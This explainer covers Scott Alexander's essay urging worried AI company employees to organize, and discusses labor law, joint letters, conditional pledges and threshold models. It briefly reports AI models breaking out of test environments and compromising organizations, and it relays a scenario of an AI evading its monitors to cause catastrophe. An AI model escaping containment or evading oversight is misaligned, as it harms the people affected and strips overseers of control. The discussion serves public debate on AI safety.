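# Scott Alexander's argument that AI company employees should unionize

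## Who wrote the essay, what prompted it, and the terms it uses

In November 2026 the American writer Scott Alexander published the essay "AI Company Employees Should Unionize" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that employees of the leading artificial intelligence companies who fear that AI may cause a catastrophe but choose to keep their jobs should organize as workers and press their employers together. He names the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff and United States labor law as possible tools.

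The essay is about employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Some of their employees, called safety-minded staff here, think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. When Alexander's essay appeared, people who share that fear had been arguing in public for two months about whether anyone who holds it should work at such a company.

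### Scott Alexander and Astral Codex Ten

"Scott Alexander" is the pen name of Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. His typical post is long and works through the evidence on a question, often medical or social. For example, the Wikipedia article *Slate Star Codex* describes a March 2020 post in which he reviewed the medical literature on face masks and concluded, against the early guidance of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that masks probably did protect people from COVID-19 under certain conditions. He opens some posts with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident he is in what follows.

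Alexander is a central figure among the rationalists, a loose community based in the San Francisco Bay Area and on the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason more carefully than people usually do, and they began discussing the dangers of superhuman AI long before most of the public had heard of those dangers. In Harper's Magazine in 2026, the critic Sam Kriss called Alexander "a titanic figure in this scene" and wrote that much of the subculture had formed around his blog.

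That is the main reason to expect AI company staff among his readers. It is unclear how many there are, but the two groups plainly overlap. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a 2013 debate on AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) uses the 62-page record of that debate to show how early Amodei's worries began. Even opponents in the current argument write as people who grew up reading the blog. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, a long attack on Alexander's position, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he has counted Alexander among his top five heroes since he was a teenager.

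### From the September resignation to the union essay

On September 7, 2026, Labor Day in the United States, a young researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

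People had left AI companies over safety before. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning, the technique behind current AI, quit Google in 2023 to warn about the technology full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Alexander writes that he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. In February 2026 another Anthropic safety researcher left to study poetry, causing only "a minor stir", according to Newton.

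The difference in September was how Coxon's former colleagues reacted. Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The most prominent, alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger had made similar statements for years, including when Anthropic had no product. Now Anthropic was a $965 billion company preparing to go public, and Hubinger's post drew 41 million views.

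Another resignation became public at the start of October. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said he had left because the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI needs. LampLighter (2026), *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a post on the news aggregator Drudge Retort, collected the reports. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, appealed to everyone who had stayed. Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, is an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

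Alexander had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts the danger of AI, to a debate. When Pinker declined, Alexander responded on October 6 with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). But he disagreed with many of his allies about whether worried staff should quit. He set out his objections in "Against SURA", which was on LessWrong by November 2, the date of the earliest replies.

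Alexander coined SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that people, companies and countries should stop building advanced AI whether or not anyone else stops, and should warn the world about it. For an AI company employee, that means quitting, whatever the job and however much better the employer may be than its rivals. The essay also uses the terms Plan A, which is to work for a global pause in AI development, and Plan C, which is the fallback if no pause comes. Under Plan C, the companies that take the danger seriously stay ahead of the others and use their lead to make AI safe. Alexander prefers Plan A. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he said that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he expects that both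 may fail, and he thinks SURA would wreck Plan C.

On November 2 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a long rebuttal to Alexander, Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. The same day, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side in Decker (2026), *Three Points About AI Safety*. On November 3 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected in Irving (2026), *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving argued that a company could pause alone for a limited time and start again if nobody followed. By November 5 Mowshowitz was calling the dispute "the big debate of the week" in his weekly news roundup, Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #193*.

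"AI Company Employees Should Unionize" was published by November 19. "Against SURA" had given safety-minded staff reasons not to leave, and the new essay discussed what they might do if they stayed. The dispute continued after that, with Buterin attacking "Against SURA" on November 28 and Ben Pace publishing a post on December 3, which opens with some regret at opposing a writer he admires.

### What safety-minded staff fear, and the two kinds of work they do

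Some people build AI models that they expect might kill them, and part of the explanation is how companies make these models. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line as they would for an ordinary program. They then test the model to find out how it behaves. A model that scores well in training can still do things its makers never wanted in a new situation.

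A weak model with the wrong goals is a nuisance. The worry is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at more or less everything, because people might not be able to correct such a system or switch it off if it had the wrong goals. Hubinger wrote bluntly in his post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon also complained about speed, accusing both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. If AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, people have less time to notice a fault before a more powerful model inherits it.

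Alignment work is research to make AI systems act as their makers intend, and capabilities work is research to make them more powerful. Coxon did capabilities work in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Hubinger does alignment work. Many jobs are harder to sort. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began in part as alignment research, but it also made chatbots something millions of people wanted to use. The distinction still matters a lot in the argument over quitting. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both Coxon and Hubinger should leave, whereas the pause that Irving defends would stop capabilities research and move people into alignment and product work.

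Some of the fear rests on things that have already happened. By September 2026, as Newton notes, Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations, and OpenAI was answering for an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of a model for a while. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which would need a far more capable system and a failure that nobody managed to contain. Decker describes one way it could go: an AI evades the other AI systems that monitor it for long enough to cause havoc with biological weapons, or to convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. He also thinks there is no realistic path to such an outcome for at least three years. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post; he says that his views are independent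 of it.)

Alexander cites a 2024 survey to answer the common suspicion that talk of AI doom is marketing, or a way to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points out that company leaders such as Amodei were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and reaches well beyond the companies, but it doesn't show that the fear is correct. Not all experts share it, and LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. The survey also doesn't measure how many people inside Anthropic or OpenAI are afraid,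 which an organizer would want to know.

A labor dispute at the AI companies would be unusual because their leaders often already agree, at least in public, with the workers' main grievance. Before the September resignation, staff of the frontier companies had circulated an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the means to slow AI development down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, among the signers. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed.

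### The labor terms

A union is an organization of workers that deals with their employer for them. Its main activity is collective bargaining, in which representatives negotiate one agreement for the whole group, so no worker has to negotiate alone. If the negotiations go badly, the workers can strike, or stop work together to pressure the employer into making concessions.

Unlike workers who resign en masse, strikers intend to come back. They withhold their work to apply pressure and can offer to resume it in exchange for something. Once Coxon had resigned, he had no more work to withhold from Anthropic. He had only his testimony left, which reached a great many people.

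The main US labor statute, the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, governs organizing, bargaining and strikes at most private employers. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), runs union elections and decides cases under the act. It certifies a union when a majority of the voters in a defined group of employees choose it. The certified union is the sole representative of everyone in that group, including those who voted against it. The employer must bargain with the union over mandatory subjects, such as pay, hours and working conditions, but does not have to agree to anything. A researcher's salary is clearly a mandatory subject. It is much less clear whether the same is true of a company's decision to train a more powerful model, which is the decision safety-minded staff most want to influence.

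Concerted activity is the legal term for what employees do together, or on behalf of one another, about their work. The NLRA can protect it whether or not the employees have a union. For example, three engineers who write jointly to their manager about punishing hours before a product launch are engaged in concerted activity. An engineer who complains only about his own bonus usually is not.

When people act together, whoever goes first takes the largest risk. A conditional pledge is one way to avoid this problem. Each person promises to act, for example by signing a public demand or walking out, but only if a stated number of others make the same promise.

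Employees of Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom have already taken the more traditional route and voted to unionize, which Obsolete's *ai worker power is near its peak* describes as a first for a frontier AI company. British law governs that vote, so American staff can learn little from it about how the NLRB would handle a petition from them.

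## Scott Alexander's case for staying and organizing

Alexander published "AI Company Employees Should Unionize" soon after "Against SURA", but readers can accept the case for organizing without accepting the earlier post. It requires only that some safety-minded staff keep their jobs. The argument has five steps:

1. Some safety-minded staff will stay at frontier AI companies.
2. Those who stay are increasingly interested in organizing as workers.
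3. Organizing need not mean forming a union that the government recognizes.
4. Skilled AI researchers are too few for a company to replace easily.
5. So if a dozen top researchers threaten to leave, their company will want to negotiate.

Even someone who wishes every employee would leave can agree with the prediction that some will stay. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, but he could still prefer that people who ignore his advice organize. He also wrote that the practical differences between his position and Alexander's are smaller than they may first appear. They are smaller still here, because the threat Alexander has in mind is a threat to leave. However, a plan to organize gives an uneasy employee a respectable reason to put off resigning, and if the organizing fails, the company will have kept a researcher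 who might otherwise have left.

Recent events fit Alexander's claim that interest in organizing is growing. Staff circulated the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and Google DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionize. But it is hard to tell how much of this interest is about catastrophe. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *What if AI safety employees unionised*, the London DeepMind drive in May was about military contracts, and staff there had started to consider "research strikes". Employees who would strike over such contracts might not be willing to do so over a training run.

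Safety-minded staff may well be a minority at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could easily lose an NLRB election for a government-recognized union. A dozen researchers acting informally don't have to persuade thousands of colleagues first, but the company has no duty to bargain with them and will talk to them only if it badly wants to keep them.

### Why a dozen researchers might be enough

Alexander contrasts top AI researchers with Starbucks baristas to show why scarcity matters. Many people could do a barista's job, so Starbucks could find replacements if its baristas stopped work. Alexander says that replacing them this way is illegal, and that the law therefore gives baristas bargaining power they would not get from the job market. He thinks the law is "hardly necessary" for top AI researchers, because their scarcity already gives them that power.

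The point about legality is doubtful. A footnote to *What if AI safety employees unionised* cites the Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, which lets employers hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over economic demands. If that is right, baristas are more vulnerable if they strike than Alexander suggests, and being hard to replace matters even more.

Obsolete had already made a similar point about AI researchers' power at the time of the DeepMind vote, describing them as irreplaceable for the moment and able to command billion-dollar pay packages. But it warned that researchers are working to automate their own jobs, and that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that researchers had little time left to organize if AI could be improving itself within nine months, as some people were saying. Alexander's five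 steps contain no deadline, but they seem to need one, because staff who wait for an unmistakable emergency before acting together might find that the company no longer needs them.

The researchers' scarcity also doesn't determine how much they could get. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's managers think losing a particular dozen people would cost $2 billion in delayed products, and that there is a one in four chance they would leave. The expected loss is $500 million, so it makes sense for the managers to grant a request that costs less than that, such as paying for outside safety tests before every release, but not one that costs more. A six-month halt in training might cost many times more. So a company could sincerely want to negotiate and still refuse what the researchers care about most. The group can improve its position by recruiting more people, which raises the cost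 of losing them, or by making its threat to leave more believable.

It is hard to make a threat to quit believable, most obviously because many researchers hold large amounts of stock that they lose if they leave before it vests. One commenter on the LessWrong post came away thinking organizing was less valuable, because it was hard to imagine a large fraction of employees giving up that stock. The reply was that some people do resign for ethical reasons, but that resigning also ends their bargaining power over the employer, which makes it "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy".

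A less obvious reason comes from Alexander's own position. He opposes SURA partly because Plan C depends on safety-minded companies staying ahead. If a manager at such a company knows that staff believe their leaving would help a more reckless competitor, the manager may reasonably doubt that they will go.

Alexander's side has some decent answers. The dozen researchers could leave for another safety-minded company, which would hurt their old employer without weakening the group of companies that Plan C relies on. They might also decide that an employer that had broken a serious promise was no longer worth keeping in the lead. And if their threat to leave worked, they wouldn't have to go. But each answer works only if the researchers have already thought about where they would go and what would make them leave, and have told the company.

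### Two earlier proposals

Two earlier posts cover these details more fully than Alexander's five steps do. *Unions for AI safety* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with one's money and career. It proposes a union for AI workers at many companies, including data scientists and hardware and software engineers. Because their expertise is hard to replace, they could slow AI development whether or not their employers wanted to. They would demand a pause, or at least a more cautious pace. If the companies refused, workers in several companies and countries would slow down or stop work at the same time.

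A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so its managers can tell staff that a pause would only put someone worse in the lead. This is the best excuse managers have, and it is much weaker if staff at several companies stop work at once. The post also proposes everyday work for the union, such as protecting employees who report safety problems and arguing for regulation, since the union would have less of a profit motive than the companies.

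Alexander acknowledged gaps in his argument. AI workers are well paid and might not see themselves as the type to join unions, though their salaries could also make a small union rich. Public support for unions in the United States had reached 71% in 2022, the highest since 1965, but he did not know whether the tech industry shared it. He was also unsure who should be allowed to join. Engineers were an easy case, but he asked about policy staff, university ethicists and even the sailors who ship semiconductors. He left open whether workers should start a new union or join an existing one such as the Industrial Workers of the World, which takes members from any trade. And if AI workers unionized more readily in some countries than in others, the geopolitical effects might do more harm than good.

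Another forum post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, relies on a different mechanism. It assumes that a company is less likely to neglect safety for the sake of profit if its whole workforce, and not only a few executives, has a say in decisions. That works only if ordinary employees care about safety at least as much as their bosses do, which commenters under both forum posts doubted. Alexander can avoid this assumption because he starts with a dozen researchers who are already worried. However, a chief executive could fairly point out that these researchers do not speak for the workforce.

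*What if AI safety employees unionised* starts with the complaint that companies have repeatedly hired talented researchers by promising to take precautions, then failed to take them. A researcher might join such a company and tell the new boss, "If you start racing, I'll quit." If the company starts racing a few months later, the researcher can quit, which is unlikely to change the company's decision, or threaten to quit next time, which the boss has less reason to believe. The author calls this problem "union-shaped" because a group might have the leverage that each person lacks alone.

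Alexander then argues that an actual union fits the problem badly. Making business strategy a subject of bargaining under the National Labor Relations Act would be a stretch. Supervisors cannot join. Many researchers are in the country on work visas and can't risk losing their jobs, and others have too much unvested stock to walk out over anything minor.

The proposed substitute is a shared pledge, in which employees would all sign the same document promising to resign if the company crossed certain red lines. A third party would hold the signatures and tell the company how many there were without revealing the names. The wording has to be identical because a manager can factor one agreement with two hundred signatures into a decision, but can't do much with two hundred slightly different personal vows. The company's behavior would trigger the pledge, whereas a conditional pledge takes effect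 once enough people have signed. A footnote does mention a system with a threshold, an encrypted service for reporting sexual assault called Callisto, in which a lawyer hears of a case only after more than a set number of people have named the same person.

The pledge might also help an honest company. Many signatures would be hard-to-fake evidence that its staff meant what they said about safety. If everyone knew about the pledge and nobody at a self-described safety company had signed it, outsiders could conclude that its staff didn't mean what they said.

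Alexander suggests that nonprofits could offer jobs to employees on visas who resign. The post treats all nonprofits as exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, but the exemption covers only some, such as nonprofit research organizations and those affiliated with universities. An exempt nonprofit could sponsor someone immediately, and grant makers could pay the legal bills. But everyone would arrive at once, so a small nonprofit might suddenly have to employ dozens of expensive researchers. The jobs would also have to be real, because paying people on these visas to do nothing is illegal. Alexander thinks there is probably a lawful way to do this but does not know what it is.

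Despite its title, Alexander's essay is closer to this pledge than to the cross-company union, because the essay and the pledge both rely on a group of people saying that they will leave. The forum post had already claimed that AI workers are hard to replace. Alexander adds a much smaller estimate of how many people it takes. A union spanning several companies and countries would need years and a large membership, and even the pledge would need many signatures, whereas his estimate is twelve people, few enough to meet in someone's living room. He also points to an organization, the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff, while the earlier writers mostly described things that somebody ought to set up.

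Alexander's smaller, five-step plan does not include a red line, a third party to judge whether the company has crossed it, or any help for people on visas. Some of these omissions matter less for famous researchers, who are in short supply. If they lose a job at one AI company, they can probably find another that will sponsor a visa, and a rival may even pay to replace their lost stock, but a second-year engineer can't count on either.

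### What the law adds if researchers are scarce

Even if top researchers hardly need the law, I think it mostly makes sense for Alexander to bring it up as a tool when you consider other employees.

A company could replace a recruiter, a policy analyst or a junior test engineer within weeks, as Starbucks could replace a barista. Yet these people may matter to the campaign, since a test engineer may be the one who knows that a worrying result never reached the final safety report. Legal protection for concerted activity may be the only protection such easily replaced employees have.

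Before a dozen star researchers can threaten to leave together, one of them has to ask another whether they feel the same way, perhaps on a chat system the company owns. Two researchers have far less power than twelve, and the company might decide it can manage without them. Being hard to replace therefore gives organizers the least leverage when they are most exposed. The law can protect two employees who discuss their working conditions as well as it protects two hundred, so it is useful early on even if the group later no longer needs it.

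A formal union could also make concessions last. Responding to the worries about visas and stock, a commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* listed terms found in existing union contracts, including a ban on firing people without just cause, immigration clauses, negotiated severance, and stock that continues to vest during a strike. Terms like these would make it less risky for ordinary employees to speak up. They would also matter if researchers were no longer scarce, because a company that could do without them would still be bound by the contract until it expired, while it might abandon an informal promise to twelve people sooner.

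The dozen could combine the two kinds of power by using their scarcity to demand that the company stay neutral while the rest of the staff decide whether to form a union. The company would give up much less by staying neutral than by agreeing to a pause, and its neutrality would turn a temporary advantage into a more lasting one.

The law has gaps, however. The scarcest researchers often lead teams, and the LessWrong author thought this would usually make them supervisors, whom the NLRA excludes. The commenter replied that leading a team is not enough by itself, because the test is whether someone has the authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct others using independent judgment. Some senior researchers would surely meet that test. It is also unclear whether a complaint about a dangerous training run counts as a complaint about working conditions. The labor lawyer Matt Bruenig was more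 optimistic about these obstacles than the LessWrong author, who added a note saying that Bruenig's comments had made a union seem more possible.

### What the staff would ask for

Alexander's argument ends with a company that wants to negotiate, but none of the five steps includes a demand. They also don't specify who would speak for the researchers or what the group would do if the company agreed to something and then quietly stopped doing it. These omissions are serious because management often agrees with the workers already. If a dozen researchers asked Anthropic to take safety seriously, it could agree immediately without changing anything.

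Alexander's other writing suggests what he might want. In the reply that Pace quotes, he favors two kinds of pause. No employer can grant the one that includes governments, but organized staff could help bring about the other, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Researchers at two or three companies could each ask their employer to promise to stop if the others did. This would revive the cross-company action in the forum post and require far fewer people, though Alexander's five steps do not go that far.

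The limited pause that Irving defends would be easier for a union to negotiate, although he offers it as advice to companies, not as a union demand. Under his proposal, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than finding a definition that suits every company, and works with others to strengthen the definition later. One employer could agree to this without waiting for other companies, and its staff would be well placed to notice if it cheated. The company would resume training if nobody else paused, so it would not be agreeing to stop competing permanently.

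Irving also points out that asking a company to pause only if others do requires somebody to judge whether that condition has been met. The evidence is often ambiguous, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Employees who promise to resign over a red line face the same problem. They may agree in advance that a certain step would be unforgivable, then disagree later about whether the company has taken it.

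The company would have a strong incentive to encourage the disagreement. The LessWrong author expected an employer that didn't care about safety to look for loopholes in the red lines. For example, if the staff had promised to resign over any training run above a certain size that lacked outside review, the company could split one large run into two smaller ones. It is also hard to decide how serious a red line should be. Nobody will believe that people would give up millions of dollars over a minor lapse, but a line that only a disaster could cross would trigger the resignations too late. Handing the decision to a third party helps only if the employees trust that person's judgment more than their own.

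Smaller demands avoid some of these problems. A company could promise, for instance, to give its staff thirty days' notice before weakening a published safety commitment. This promise would burden the company little, and everyone would know whether the company had kept it. It would not stop a dangerous training run, but it would give researchers a month to decide whether they were prepared to leave.

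## The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff and organizing without a certified union

Alexander names one organization to which worried employees might turn, the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff. It has a website, but little else about it is clear, including who founded it and when, who funds it, and how many employees belong. It is also unclear what it asks of companies, what help it offers staff, and how it would keep members' names from their employers.

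The best-documented staff pressure on AI companies seems to have arisen without the Coalition. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic challenged their executives through public posts, joint letters and internal argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called off a further $25 million donation to a political group that backs the AI industry after some researchers publicly attacked the group. Employees also said they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, while OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Curi does not mention the Coalition, which may have been too new or too small to notice.

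A group like this has good reasons to be secretive. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a colleague who read the news might well decide to keep quiet.

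Before signing up, a researcher should want to know who holds the Coalition's membership list, what they would do if a court demanded it, and whether any of the Coalition's money comes from people with a stake in a rival AI company. The Coalition could answer these questions without revealing its members' names.

### Andrea Dehlendorf and the Walmart precedent

Alexander's essay also links to a Substack post, "Across industries, people who want...", by the labor organizer Andrea Dehlendorf. It is unclear whether she has any role in the Coalition, but her career is relevant because she has spent much of it organizing people who had no certified union.

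Dehlendorf is a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. According to a biography published by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, she worked on campaigns with janitors and hotel workers for three large unions. She then co-founded and led United for Respect, an organization for low-wage workers, and helped launch Athena, a coalition that challenges Amazon's power. United for Respect grew out of OUR Walmart, which she was co-directing by 2016.

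OUR Walmart was a membership organization of current and former Walmart workers. In October 2012 workers walked out of stores in several cities, the first such walkout in the company's five decades, as The Nation's *Walmart Workers Walk Out* reported. About 200 people also went to the company's headquarters in Arkansas during its annual investors' meeting. A human resources executive invited them to meet with his department individually, and they shouted back that they were there as a group. Because OUR Walmart was not a certified union, Walmart did not have to bargain with its representatives, and the executive could offer only individual meetings. The strikers' demands included rehiring people Walmart had fired for taking part in OUR Walmart.

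The organization later did much of its work online. About 60,000 people were active in its Facebook discussion groups, according to Fortune's *American Workers Try to Organize* (2016). It also built an app, WorkIt, which Dehlendorf and a colleague described in an interview with Jones and Goddard. The app combined AI with the knowledge of OUR Walmart's members to answer workers' questions about their rights and the company's policies.

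Walmart had well over a million employees in the United States, so 60,000 was only a few percent. That was far too few to win a company-wide election but enough to run a national organization, which could give some encouragement to safety-minded staff who are a minority at their company.

The comparison is weaker on secrecy. A cashier who posts anonymously in a group of thousands is hard to identify, but if only nine people know about a problem in a training run and one of them tells an outside group, the company has only nine people to interview.

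### Confidential networks and joint letters

Worried employees can most simply start with a confidential network. One person sounds out a colleague they trust, away from the company's chat system, and each of them approaches one or two more. Eventually they have to decide whether to keep a full list of members. They can give one to an outsider, such as a lawyer, or let each member know only a few others. The second method limits the damage if someone talks, but then nobody knows how large the network is.

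A secret network lets people compare what managers have told them and learn that others are worried too. It can't easily put pressure on a company, because managers have no reason to make concessions to a group whose size and leaders they don't know. A union seeking certification also needs secrecy at first, but winning the election gives it a public result and representatives the company must deal with.

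Members of a network who are willing to be named publicly can write a joint letter. A few people draft it, collect signatures privately, and publish all the names at once so that nobody has to be the only signer. The drafters have to choose between stronger wording and more signatures. Mowshowitz thought the "Pacing the Frontier" letter balanced the two about as well as anyone could, though he would have been more explicit about the risk of extinction.

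By July 30, two days after its release, the letter had more than 1,200 signers from leading AI companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) listed several senior signers, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Executives could sign more easily because the letter was addressed to the US government and didn't require any company to stop doing anything.

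In other letters, workers have confronted their employer directly. In May 2026, Meta employees posted flyers in at least five US offices against a program that collects data on how they use their computers and trains AI models on it. More than 1,600 workers signed a petition against the program, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). A month earlier, more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter to the company. The Meta signers had more leverage because they still had work they could withhold. Staff can also threaten in writing to withhold their work, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

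The main disadvantage of a joint letter, compared with a certified union, is that employees have little means of following up. The company doesn't have to reply, and if it makes a promise, the signers have no contract to enforce and often no organization to check whether the promise is kept. Six months later, some of them will have changed jobs. Their names remain public, so they still bear the risk after the pressure on the company has faded.

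### Members-only unions and shared funds

A members-only union is more durable. Workers join voluntarily, pay dues, elect officers and decide on demands, but they don't ask the NLRB for an election. The Alphabet Workers Union, at Google's parent company, began this way. Such a union can start with a small minority of the staff and take members from several companies, which would suit a group mainly concerned about a race between those companies.

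The Coalition also avoids a certification fight that it might lose. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who have just published a book on tech labor, are veterans of several union drives at tech workplaces. Cory Doctorow (2026) writes in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"* that those drives had some astounding early successes and then met ferocious resistance during Donald Trump's second term. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with Tan and Redwine, concludes that tech workers will have to experiment to learn how to use power on the job.

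An employer has no duty to bargain with an uncertified union. If it agrees to talk, the union represents only its members, and the company can point to everyone who hasn't joined. Members also pay dues for bargaining that may never happen, so the union has to be useful in other ways. For example, it could advise members on employment contracts or find an experienced person to accompany a nervous employee to a meeting with management.

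A minority group can still campaign on issues that a pay contract would never cover. In March 2026, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* opposed the use of tech workers' labor for mass surveillance or war and called on Congress to stop government agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant.

Any of these groups could add a shared fund for legal bills and living costs. Donors or members would pay in, a small committee would write the rules, and employees who lose their jobs would apply. A fund with $3 million could give 50 junior employees $10,000 a month for six months. Or it could replace the roughly $2 million in stock that one person in Daniel Kokotajlo's position stood to lose, and have $1 million left. So the fund could help many junior employees pay rent, but it could replace very little of the unvested stock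 that keeps senior researchers in their jobs.

The committee would also have to decide whether to pay people before their disputes were settled. If it waited for a court to rule on a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three firings, the money would come too late to help with the rent, but paying immediately might sometimes support someone who had leaked something dangerous. A certified union can try to protect jobs by negotiating a ban on firing without just cause. A fund by itself only makes losing a job less painful, though US law may also protect members of uncertified groups from some retaliation.

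### How a conditional pledge works

All of these arrangements require somebody to take a risk before knowing whether others will follow. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a conditional pledge to deal with this. Organizers would first survey employees of frontier AI companies, asking which version of the pledge they might sign and, if none, what is stopping them. They would then circulate a statement committing every signer to stop working on more powerful models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier company sign.

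The post lets signers stop work in several ways. They could take a vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety projects. Like strikers, they would still be employees, and some might even keep their stock. The post also expects benefits even if the walkout never happens. The survey, for instance, would show both whether researchers are worried and what they would be prepared to do about it.

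The pledge covers every frontier company because no company wants to slow down alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July. But this requirement also lets the staff of any one company block the pledge by not signing. If N is 50, the pledge binds nobody when 400 people sign at one company, 300 at another and 49 at a third. The pledge is also meant to be international, so it would presumably need signers at Chinese companies, where joining a public walkout could be much more dangerous.

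People would sign this pledge publicly. They wouldn't have to stop work until enough others had signed, but their managers could see the first few names from the start, and that can determine whether the pledge succeeds.

### A worked example with 100 researchers

Two hypothetical companies each have 100 researchers and are identical except for one person. Every researcher has a threshold, the number of others who must threaten to leave before he or she does too. The threats are public, so everyone can see how many people have made them.

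| Number of researchers | Others each one needs at Company A | Others each one needs at Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | Will never join | Will never join |

At Company A, one researcher joins first without waiting for others. The researcher who needs one other follows, then the one who needs two, until five have joined. Five is enough for the sixth researcher to join, six is enough for the next 14, and the resulting 20 is enough for the group of 60. The total stops at 80.

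Company B also gets to five. But its sixth researcher is slightly more cautious and wants six others to act first, as do the next 14, so nobody else acts. Management faces five people instead of 80 because one researcher out of 100 wanted one more colleague to go first.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out this model in a 1978 paper, "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior". In his best-known example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot even if no one else does, another will riot after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost the same.

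So it is risky to judge how worried a company's staff are by how many speak up. An observer at Company B would see five people speaking up and might never guess that 75 more were willing to join them. The example also suggests that management could prevent this with a single promotion, offered to the sixth researcher. Firing someone, even for unrelated reasons, could also work if it makes many people wait for a few more colleagues to join before they act.

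Now suppose that the researchers at Company B use a secret count. Each can sign a pledge to threaten to leave if at least 40 of them sign. A lawyer outside the company collects the signatures and reveals nothing until there are 40. Anyone who signs knows that the pledge will take effect only alongside at least 39 others. That satisfies everyone whose threshold is 20 or less, so 80 people are willing to sign. The lawyer announces the result, and management faces 80 researchers instead of the five who would have come forward in public, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

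The organizers have to choose the required number of signatures carefully. With 40, half of the willing people could forget to sign or lose their nerve, and the pledge would still take effect. With 90, it wouldn't take effect, because only 80 people would sign. Six would also fail, because only five people at Company B are willing to act with just five others. Real organizers can't see anybody's threshold, so they would have to guess, and the survey that the LessWrong post proposes would help them guess better.

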